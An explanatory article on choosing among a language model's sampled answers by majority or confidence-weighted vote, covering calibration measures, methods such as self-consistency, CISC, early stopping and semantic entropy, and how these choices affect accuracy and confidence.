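# Choosing among a language model's sampled answers by agreement, and what the choice does to calibration

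## Sampled answers, confidence and calibration explained

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting how a given text continues. Chance usually plays a part in what it writes, so it may give different answers to the same question. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the correct answer is Michio Sugeno. A model asked this question ten times might, for example, name Sugeno six times, Kazuo Tanaka three times and Linus Pauling once.

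A system that shows its user a single answer must decide which name to return and what to tell the user about the chance that it is right. Returning the most frequent answer gives the correct name here. But if Tanaka had appeared six times and the correct name three, the same rule would have returned Tanaka, and a system in use has no answer key to tell the two cases apart. Deciding what chance to report is harder. The obvious figure is 60%, because six of the ten samples (answers drawn at random from the model) agree. Only a test on many questions can show whether answers given by six samples in ten are right 60% of the time.

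### How a model produces different answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

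The model defines a probability for every possible answer, though there are too many to list. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to its probability, adding it to the text, and repeating.

A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 they keep these values. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At a low temperature the most likely token is drawn more often, so the samples agree more even though the model hasn't changed. A report that 60% of samples agreed therefore means little unless it also gives the temperature. Wei and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of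 Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used 0.5 for some models and 0.7 for others.

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches one. Choosing the most likely token at every step is called greedy decoding, and it gives nearly the same answer each time. It does not always find the most likely answer. For example, an answer might start with "Kazuo" with probability 0.6 and "Michio" with probability 0.4. If two surnames are equally likely after "Kazuo" and "Sugeno" always follows "Michio", greedy decoding starts with "Kazuo" and produces a full name that has probability 0.3. "Michio Sugeno" has probability 0.4 and would be the most common answer in a large number of samples.

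The difference matters more when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This written reasoning is known as a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a sum: three cars stand in a parking lot, two more arrive, and the model writes "3 + 2 = 5" and a sentence or two around it before giving 5 as its answer. Many different chains can lead to the same final answer, so the probability of that answer is a sum over all of them:

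p(answer | question) = sum over all chains of p(chain, answer | question)

Greedy decoding follows a single chain of reasoning, so one mistake can make the answer wrong. An alternative is to sample several chains and count only their final answers. Each answer's share of the samples is a rough estimate of its total probability across all the chains that lead to it. Wang and colleagues named the method of returning the most common answer "self-consistency".

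Outside users cannot always set the temperature or see token probabilities. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove both from their requests whenever a model's reasoning is on, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Users of either model can still send the same question ten times and count the answers, at whatever setting the company has fixed. Researchers who want to vary the temperature or read the probabilities mostly use open models that they can run themselves, which are often much smaller.

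### Measuring whether confidence is any good

Accuracy is the fraction of answers that are correct. Confidence is any number given as the probability that a particular answer is correct, however that number is produced.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that among the answers with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. If a calibrated system attaches 0.8 to a hundred answers, about eighty of them are right. A confidence score discriminates well if correct answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination therefore depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values.

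The table below shows ten invented answers, five right and five wrong, with three different confidence scores for the same answers.

| Answers | Result | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| | **ECE** (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
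| | **AUROC** (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | **Brier score** (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

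ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Under score A, four answers have confidence 0.9 and three of them are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. Another four have confidence 0.6 and two are right, a gap of 0.1. The last two have confidence 0.2 and neither is right, a gap of 0.2. The average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14. Score A is overconfident because confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin.

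The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Under score A, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 19.5 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 19.5/25 = 0.78. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

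Score B gives every answer 0.5. Half the answers are right, so B is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for finding the wrong ones. Score C gives every correct answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, so it ranks them perfectly, yet a user who took the numbers at face value would expect 97% of the answers to be right when only half are. C is easier to repair, because anyone with enough questions whose answers are known could learn this pattern and relabel the numbers. Relabelling doesn't help B, because it gives right and wrong answers the same number.

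Which property matters more depends on the use. A company with staff to check the weakest tenth of a model's answers needs a good ranking. If it wants to accept only answers with at least a 95% chance of being right, it needs confidence scores that match how often the answers are right.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a system can push its ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence, which is what score B does. ECE also depends on the bins, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out, and not all researchers draw the bins the same way. The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. A has the best Brier score on the ten answers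 above.

### Where the confidence number comes from

Confidence is usually estimated from token probabilities, the model's own statement of its confidence, or agreement among samples, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the methods by these three sources.

A confidence score can be computed directly from token probabilities, which the model produces anyway. The product of these probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead. The model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) noted in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports particularly marked overconfidence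 when the score comes from the answer tokens alone. This is probably because the chain of thought has already settled the answer, so the model copies it with a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning was wrong.

Training affects these probabilities too. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but versions trained further on human feedback appeared badly calibrated. Raising the temperature of those versions to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The models date from 2022, but the finding suggests that further training can sharpen a model's probabilities, and so increase the agreement among its sampled answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

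The text placed before an answer changes its token probability. In the preprint *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts, using five open models of seven to nine billion parameters and four sets of questions. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The confidence that the models stated in words had an AUROC of 0.702 on the same answers, which was better than token confidence after the bare question but worse than token confidence after the original prompt. A claim that one source of confidence beats another therefore needs to specify how both were measured.

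Stated confidence is the simplest kind to obtain, because the prompt just asks for an answer and a number from 0 to 100. It works with any model, including those that hide their token probabilities. But the numbers can be nearly useless. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65.1% of its answers were right, and the confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.548). On trivia questions the scores separated them better (AUROC 0.700), though the model was still overconfident (68% stated, 50% correct).

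In a related method, P(True), Kadavath and colleagues let the model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its proposed answer and asked whether that answer was (A) True or (B) False. The score was the probability of the token for "True". In the example at the start, the system would submit "Michio Sugeno" and might get 0.7. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 0.5, but adding examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Where a company hides token probabilities, an experimenter can ask the model the True-or-False question many times and count how often it answers "True", as *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) did.

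An experimenter can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. This requires neither the model's hidden numbers nor a self-assessment. *Just Ask for Calibration* took ten samples per question, used a language model to decide whether differently worded answers meant the same thing, and returned the most common answer. Wei and colleagues took a hundred samples and matched the text of the answers.

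Agreement can be measured in more than one way. The vote share, the fraction of samples that give the winning answer, is 0.6 in the example. Hobelsberger and colleagues instead averaged the similarity of every pair of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs. With six answers for Sugeno, three for Tanaka and one for someone else, 18 pairs match (15 for Sugeno and 3 for Tanaka), so the score is 0.4 if matching pairs count as 1 and all others as 0. Because the two measures give different figures for the same samples, at most one can be the right estimate of the chance that Sugeno is correct. Both also give a perfect score to a model that repeats the same wrong answer every time, a weakness that Hobelsberger and colleagues acknowledge.

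A system that samples several answers thus uses agreement to choose one, and often to set its confidence in that answer. Is the most common answer more likely to be correct than a single sample? And when the system has chosen an answer because it had the highest count, does the confidence still match how often such answers are correct?

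## Choosing by majority vote and by weighted vote

Returning the most common of several sampled answers usually beats asking once. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with self-consistency, which has three steps:

1. The prompt contains a few worked examples with written-out reasoning, followed by the new question. The model completes this prompt m times, with randomness on, and each completion is a chain of thought that ends in an answer.
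2. A short program extracts the final answer from each chain. For arithmetic it takes the first number after the words "The answer is".
3. The program counts the extracted answers and returns the one with the largest count.

As a formula, with a_i for the answer of the i-th sample:

chosen answer = the a with the largest value of sum over i of 1(a_i = a)

The term 1(a_i = a) is 1 if sample i gave answer a, and 0 otherwise. It depends only on the answer, so chains with different reasoning but the same answer add to the same count. Counting answers this way estimates the sum over chains given in the previous section.

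In one test question, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a Google model, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The vote counts both chains toward 25.

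This rule is usually called majority vote, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. Five votes out of forty are enough if no other answer gets more than four. As the number of samples grows, the winner converges to the mode, the answer to which the model gives the highest total probability, so drawing more samples won't correct the result if the mode is wrong.

### The original results

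Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question from each of four models and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared the vote with greedy decoding from the same prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The GPT-3 row shows the stronger of the two versions they tried.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | CommonsenseQA, greedy | CommonsenseQA, vote |
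|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 57.9 | 63.1 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-3 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 |

Voting helped every model on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, but by very different amounts. PaLM-540B gained 17.9 points on GSM8K and only 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. On a puzzle asking for the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero with and without voting. Most of the gain from voting came from the first five or ten samples.

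Most of the gain from voting seems to come from the variety that sampling brings to the reasoning, not just from having forty answers to count. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the worked examples in the prompt forty times, took the greedy answer each time and held a vote among those answers. This raised LaMDA-137B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, while a vote among forty sampled chains of reasoning raised it to 27.7%.

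These models are now four years old, and the figures are of historical interest. They do show why the method spread, since it needs no extra training, second model or answer key. Its drawback is that forty samples take roughly forty times as much computation as one.

### Weighting votes by probability

A plain vote counts a fluent, confident chain and a muddled one equally. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the votes by the model's token probabilities. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, the plain vote reached 74.4% accuracy. Weighting each vote by the probability of its whole chain reduced this to 59.9%, while weighting by the length-normalised probability (the geometric mean per token) gave 74.1%.

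The first result is unsurprising because longer chains have much lower probabilities, so a single short chain can outweigh all the others. The weighting also counts probability twice, since sampling already produces likely chains more often.

Length normalisation removes the first problem but leaves the weights nearly equal. Suppose six samples with a weight of 0.80 each support one answer and three with a weight of 0.85 each support another. The totals are 4.80 and 2.55, so the answer with more votes still wins. Dividing each total by its number of votes reduced accuracy to 22.1%, because it ignores how many votes an answer has and lets a single stray answer win if its chain is slightly more probable than the rest.

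Wang and colleagues inferred that the model was not well calibrated and so could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, which they said explained why earlier researchers had trained separate models to rank solutions. Strictly, an inability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones is a failure of discrimination rather than calibration. Their evidence for it is also incomplete, because scores that are close together may still rank correct solutions above wrong ones. Such small differences have little effect on a weighted sum, but a rule that enlarges them could do better.

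### Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency

A method of this kind came from Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, or CISC, first obtains a confidence score c_i for each sample. It then turns the scores into weights with a softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

w_i = exp(c_i / T) ÷ sum over j of exp(c_j / T)

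The answer with the largest total weight wins. T is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the sampling temperature. When T is very large, all weights are equal and CISC is a plain vote. As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the sample with the highest score, so the number of samples that give each answer no longer matters.

Suppose a model answers the question about the Rosenblatt Award five times. It answers Kazuo Tanaka three times, with a confidence of 0.70 each time, and Michio Sugeno, the correct answer, twice, with a confidence of 0.80 each time.

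| Rule | Total for Tanaka | Total for Sugeno | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 3 | 2 | Tanaka |
| Raw scores as weights | 2.1 | 1.6 | Tanaka |
| CISC, T = 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Tanaka |
| CISC, T = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | Sugeno |
| CISC, T = 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Sugeno |

At T = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 in confidence makes one vote count e, or about 2.7, times as much as another, so two confident votes can outweigh three less confident ones. The same weighting would overturn a correct majority if the two confident samples were wrong. Sugeno's weighted share of 0.64 is not the probability that the answer is right, since changing T can move it from 0.42 to 0.99 with the same five samples.

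Taubenfeld and colleagues tested CISC on nine open models of 2 to 123 billion parameters and about 17,000 questions from four sets: GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They drew thirty samples per question and simulated smaller sample sizes by drawing subsets. P(True), applied to the reasoning as well as the answer, was the best confidence score. Computing it adds about twenty prompt tokens and one generated token to a reasoning chain of several hundred tokens.

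With this score, ten samples under CISC were as accurate as 18.6 under the plain vote on average, which is 46% fewer samples. With five samples, the reduction was 41%. For an equal number of samples, the relative gains in accuracy were much smaller, at 1.1% with ten samples and 1.6% with five. The accuracy of a plain vote rises slowly after the first few samples, so it needs many more to match even a small improvement.

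Much of the improvement comes from breaking ties, which are common among five samples. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used the weights only to break ties in the plain vote, they still obtained an improvement of 1.3% with five samples and 0.7% with ten, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% when they weighted every vote. Ignoring the vote count and returning the answer of the most confident of ten samples reduced accuracy by a relative 4.5%.

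Enlarging the differences helped with every score they tried. For P(True), the saving at ten samples rose from 32% with raw scores to 46% with a tuned T. But unlike self-consistency, CISC with a tuned T needs labelled questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues used a tenth of the questions to set T for each model and type of score. A bad value can make CISC worse than the plain vote. When the models stated their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 and T stayed at 1, CISC did 1.4% worse with ten samples.

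### Confidence within a question and between questions

A confidence score can improve a vote only if it differs between answers to the same question. In the CISC study, Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it also discriminates very well between correct and incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.95 over all the answers. But weighting by this score doesn't change the vote, because all samples for the same question get the same weight.

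A weighted vote needs a confidence score that separates correct from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues call this within-question discrimination. To measure it, they take every pair of one correct and one wrong sampled answer to the same question and compute the fraction in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Random scores would give 50% on average. The table shows their results, averaged over all models and question sets. They rescaled the scores before computing the expected calibration error.

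| Score | ECE (lower is better) | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved by CISC at a budget of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting, and the worst-calibrated score was the second most useful. Ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by usefulness. Four scores are too few to establish a general rule, but the thought experiment shows that better calibration need not make a score more useful. Even P(True) was only modestly better than chance, since it did not give the correct sample the higher score in almost four pairs out of ten.

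Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured a single score in both ways on the same samples. The questions were GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice problems in biology, chemistry and physics, on most of which voting lowered this model's accuracy. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model without special training in long reasoning, and it answered each question 64 times. The score was the answer-token margin:

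margin = ln p(letter given) − ln p(most likely other letter)

The margin is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A margin of 10 nats means that the model assigned the letter it wrote about 22,000 times the probability of the next most likely letter.

Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had a margin above 10 nats. The difference is 5.86 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.60 to 9.94, so a high margin is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Bahuguna then compared correct and incorrect samples within each of the 186 questions that had both. The average difference was −1.42 points, with an interval from −5.01 to +2.15. Because this interval includes zero, the comparison gives no evidence that the margin helps in choosing between two conflicting samples, though a small advantage of up to two points remains possible.

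The likely reason is that the chain of thought has already settled the answer, which is also the reason given earlier for overconfidence in answer tokens. Samples that disagreed with the winning answer to their question still had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna registered thresholds for this finding in advance and tested them once, on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

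Token probabilities may still help a vote. In the CISC tests, the length-normalised probability of the whole chain gave some indication of which answers to the same question were correct. Bahuguna also cites experiments by Iwase and colleagues in which reasoning models, restarted from the middle of a chain, returned to the same answer more often when that answer was correct. Differences between samples of a question may be visible in the reasoning long before the final letter. The margin result comes from one model and one set of questions. A workshop accepted an earlier version of the paper, but its reviewers did not see that result.

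### Self-certainty and learned rankings

Another score uses the model's probabilities for all tokens it could have written, as well as those it did write. Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, measure how far the distribution at each step is from one in which every token is equally likely. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens:

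self-certainty = −(1 ÷ nV) × sum over steps i and tokens j of ln(V × p_ij)

The score is zero if the model has no preference at any step, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens.

Choosing the sample with the highest self-certainty does worse than voting. With Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH set and 64 samples, its accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 63.4% for the plain vote and 49.1% for one sample. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They rank the N samples by self-certainty and give the vote of the sample ranked r a weight of (N − r + 1)^p. Setting p to 0 gives the plain vote, and a very large p selects the top-ranked sample's answer.

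They illustrate the rule with a problem about the price of sixteen glasses. The correct answer is 64 dollars. Of six samples, the most certain gave 12.5, the next two gave 64 and the three least certain gave 50. A plain majority vote gives 50, and choosing the sample with the highest self-certainty gives 12.5. With p = 1, the samples get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, from most to least certain, so 64 wins with nine votes against six for each of the others.

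The average benefit was much smaller. The best of the four reported values of p raised accuracy on MATH from 63.4% to 64.1% with 64 samples, while p = 2 lowered it to 60.0%. This method avoids nearly equal weights because ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, but it still needs a value of p that suits the task.

With enough labelled questions, a system can learn to weigh several clues together. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, a student workshop paper, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking program on five features of each candidate answer, including its share of the votes relative to the leader and how well the steps behind it fit together. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, the ranking program did better with 18 samples from Llama 3.1 8B than the plain vote did with 99. When asked who wrote *Intensity*,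 the model named Stephen King 47 times and the correct author, Dean Koontz, 42 times, so the plain vote chose the wrong answer. On mathematics, the ranking program was only competitive with the other methods.

### Deciding when to stop sampling

A vote can also use fewer samples if the system stops sampling once the outcome is clear. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced this idea as Adaptive-Consistency, and *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) gives a simple form of the rule. Let v1 be the current number of votes for the leading answer and v2 the number for the runner-up. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand for the leader's true share of the votes for these two answers, that share follows a Beta(v1 + 1, v2 + 1) distribution given the votes so far. The system stops when the probability that the share exceeds one half passes a chosen threshold.

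With a threshold of 0.95, the system can stop after four identical answers, because the probability is then 1 − 0.5^5, or about 0.97. After three identical answers it is only 0.94. With six answers for Sugeno and three for Tanaka, the probability is only 0.83, so the system would continue sampling. Easy questions therefore use few samples, and questions with divided answers use many.

The 0.97 is the probability that the leading answer would stay ahead of the runner-up if sampling continued indefinitely. As *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) makes explicit, this is the probability that the leading answer is the mode, not that it is correct. A model that always repeats the same mistake satisfies the rule after four samples.

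More recent rules add other information or stronger guarantees. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses each sample's confidence to compute how probable each answer is. Over five sets of reasoning questions, it cut the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote. Checking the count after every sample raises the risk of stopping when an answer leads only by chance. *BARS* (2026) uses bounds that remain valid however often the system checks, and it can decline to answer if the budget is too small to decide.

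Questions on which the sampled answers are closely split can require a very large number of samples. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites results in which the number needed depends on the square of the gap between the leading answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples. The survey in *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) describes some methods that therefore predict a budget before sampling begins, or divide one budget among many questions. It also notes that a rule that cuts five samples to two reduces computation by at most a factor of 2.5, whereas skipping the vote avoids all the computation the vote would have required.

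### What voting still adds to reasoning models

Training leads many current models to write long chains of thought, in which they often check and correct themselves before answering. A single sample from such a model already uses a lot of computation, so a vote might correct fewer errors.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested voting on open reasoning models with 512 samples per question. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, which is similar to self-certainty. One of their methods weights each of the 512 votes by the sample's average confidence. Another keeps only the 10% of samples with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens and takes a weighted vote among them. The table gives percentage accuracy on two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

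| Model | Competition | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Top tenth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

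The plain vote still helps these models on hard problems, adding between 5 and 14 points. However, raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME took 511 extra samples per question and 100 million extra tokens. Fu and colleagues saved up to 84.7% of the tokens by stopping chains as soon as their confidence fell too low.

Voting helps less on easier questions, and when a model nearly always gets a question right, the extra samples are mostly wasted money. Althoubi (2026), in the preprint *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared four reasoning and four non-reasoning configurations of open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Going from one sample to a vote among eight added 1.1 points to the accuracy of the reasoning models, which was already about 95%, and 3.5 points to that of the others. Errors fell by a quarter in both groups. *Self-Consistency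 Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) likewise reports that gains on modern models level off early, and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts.

In the table above, no confidence-weighted vote differs from the plain vote by more than 0.3 points. Keeping only the top tenth of samples by confidence raised DeepSeek-8B's score on HMMT by 14 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 4. HMMT has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 repetitions, which reduces the noise from sampling but doesn't make the set of problems any larger. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 samples per question and found that similar weights changed the vote only marginally unless the filter discarded nine samples in ten. That filter leaves about 13 votes, compared with 51 in Fu and colleagues' experiment,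 so the two studies do not contradict each other.

Althoubi ran a broader test of weighting, covering 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight model configurations and five sets of questions, with eight samples per question. No combination significantly beat the plain vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. Only five did without the correction, fewer than the roughly fourteen expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so switching between them could not have changed overall accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

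Althoubi's result does not refute the CISC results. Althoubi's largest test set had 500 problems, too few to reliably detect a one percent improvement, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues used 17,000 questions and tuned their weights for each model. Still, the result suggests that a user who adds untested weights to a vote should expect very little improvement.

Such weights can even favour wrong answers. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, which changes the output but not the model's parameters. A higher probability for the answer tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when it was on. A weighting rule tuned in one mode would therefore favour wrong samples in the other.

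Average accuracy can hide how many correct answers a method loses. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) proposes counting separately the wrong answers a method corrects (rescues) and the correct answers it makes wrong (regressions). A method with ten rescues and eight regressions has the same net gain as one with two rescues and no regressions. The study tested three open reasoning models on competition mathematics, letting the results of executed programs override the vote and varying how much agreement an override could overturn. Accuracy gains were similar across these limits, but the number of correct answers lost varied.

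## Agreement among free-text answers and coherence across questions

The voting rules described so far count identical answers, which works for numbers, letters and names but not for sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, imagine a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. A program that compares strings treats these as three different answers and gives "Paris" a share of 0.5, although the model names that city with probability 0.9. If the model spread that 0.9 evenly over ten wordings, each would have a probability of 0.09 and "London" would win the vote with 0.1.

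Long answers rarely match word for word, so if only exact matches count, almost every answer gets one vote and the count can't separate them. Voting on free-text answers therefore requires a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and mistakes in that judgement make the count wrong.

### Asking the model which answer is most consistent

The simplest judge is the model itself. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, sampled eight responses, put them all into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. On mathematics, where an ordinary vote is also possible, the two methods had similar accuracy (in percent):

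| Model | Test | Greedy | Ordinary vote | Universal Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | GSM8K | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| PaLM 2-L | MATH | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | 73.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | MATH | 33.2 | 38.0 | 38.1 |

The method also works on free-text answers, where an ordinary vote doesn't. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common false beliefs. On its free-text version, an automatic judge rated 67.7% of the chosen PaLM 2-L answers as truthful, compared with 62.1% under greedy decoding. In another example, each sampled answer was a list of names, and no two lists matched. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

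Language models count imperfectly, and a longer prompt makes the task harder. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of responses from eight to sixteen, accuracy on GSM8K fell. The order of the responses can matter too. With eight responses in shuffled order, PaLM 2-L reached 89.7% on GSM8K, well above the 82.9% for a response picked at random, so it was not choosing by position alone. But when Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, gave their model as many of fifty long answers as would fit, it picked the first one most of the time.

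Agreement may also be the wrong criterion. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, a score for word overlap with an expert's summary rose from 40.2 to 42.4. Universal Self-Consistency provides no vote share that could serve as confidence, because the model returns its choice without a count of the answers that agree with it.

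### Grouping answers by meaning

A system can still count agreement among free-text answers if it first groups those that have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but it entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it is a reply to "What is the capital of France?"

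The procedure takes the sampled answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. A small language model trained to recognise entailment takes the question with both answers and classifies whether each answer implies the other. If both implications hold, the new answer joins that group, and if it fits no group, it starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these classifications by hand and found 92.7% correct on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

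They used the groups to compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the model's answers spread over different meanings:

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p(group) × ln p(group)

The entropy is zero when all answers mean the same thing. In the Paris example, it is 0.94 if the three wordings count separately and 0.33 if the two wordings for Paris are merged. A group's probability can come from token probabilities or from the fraction of samples in the group, which is a vote share counted by meaning.

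Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). The version that counts samples performed about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. The researchers graded a separate sample drawn at low temperature, so semantic entropy did not choose the answer. A system can choose by vote by returning a member of the largest group, but neither voting nor error detection by semantic entropy helps when the model repeats the same error in every sample.

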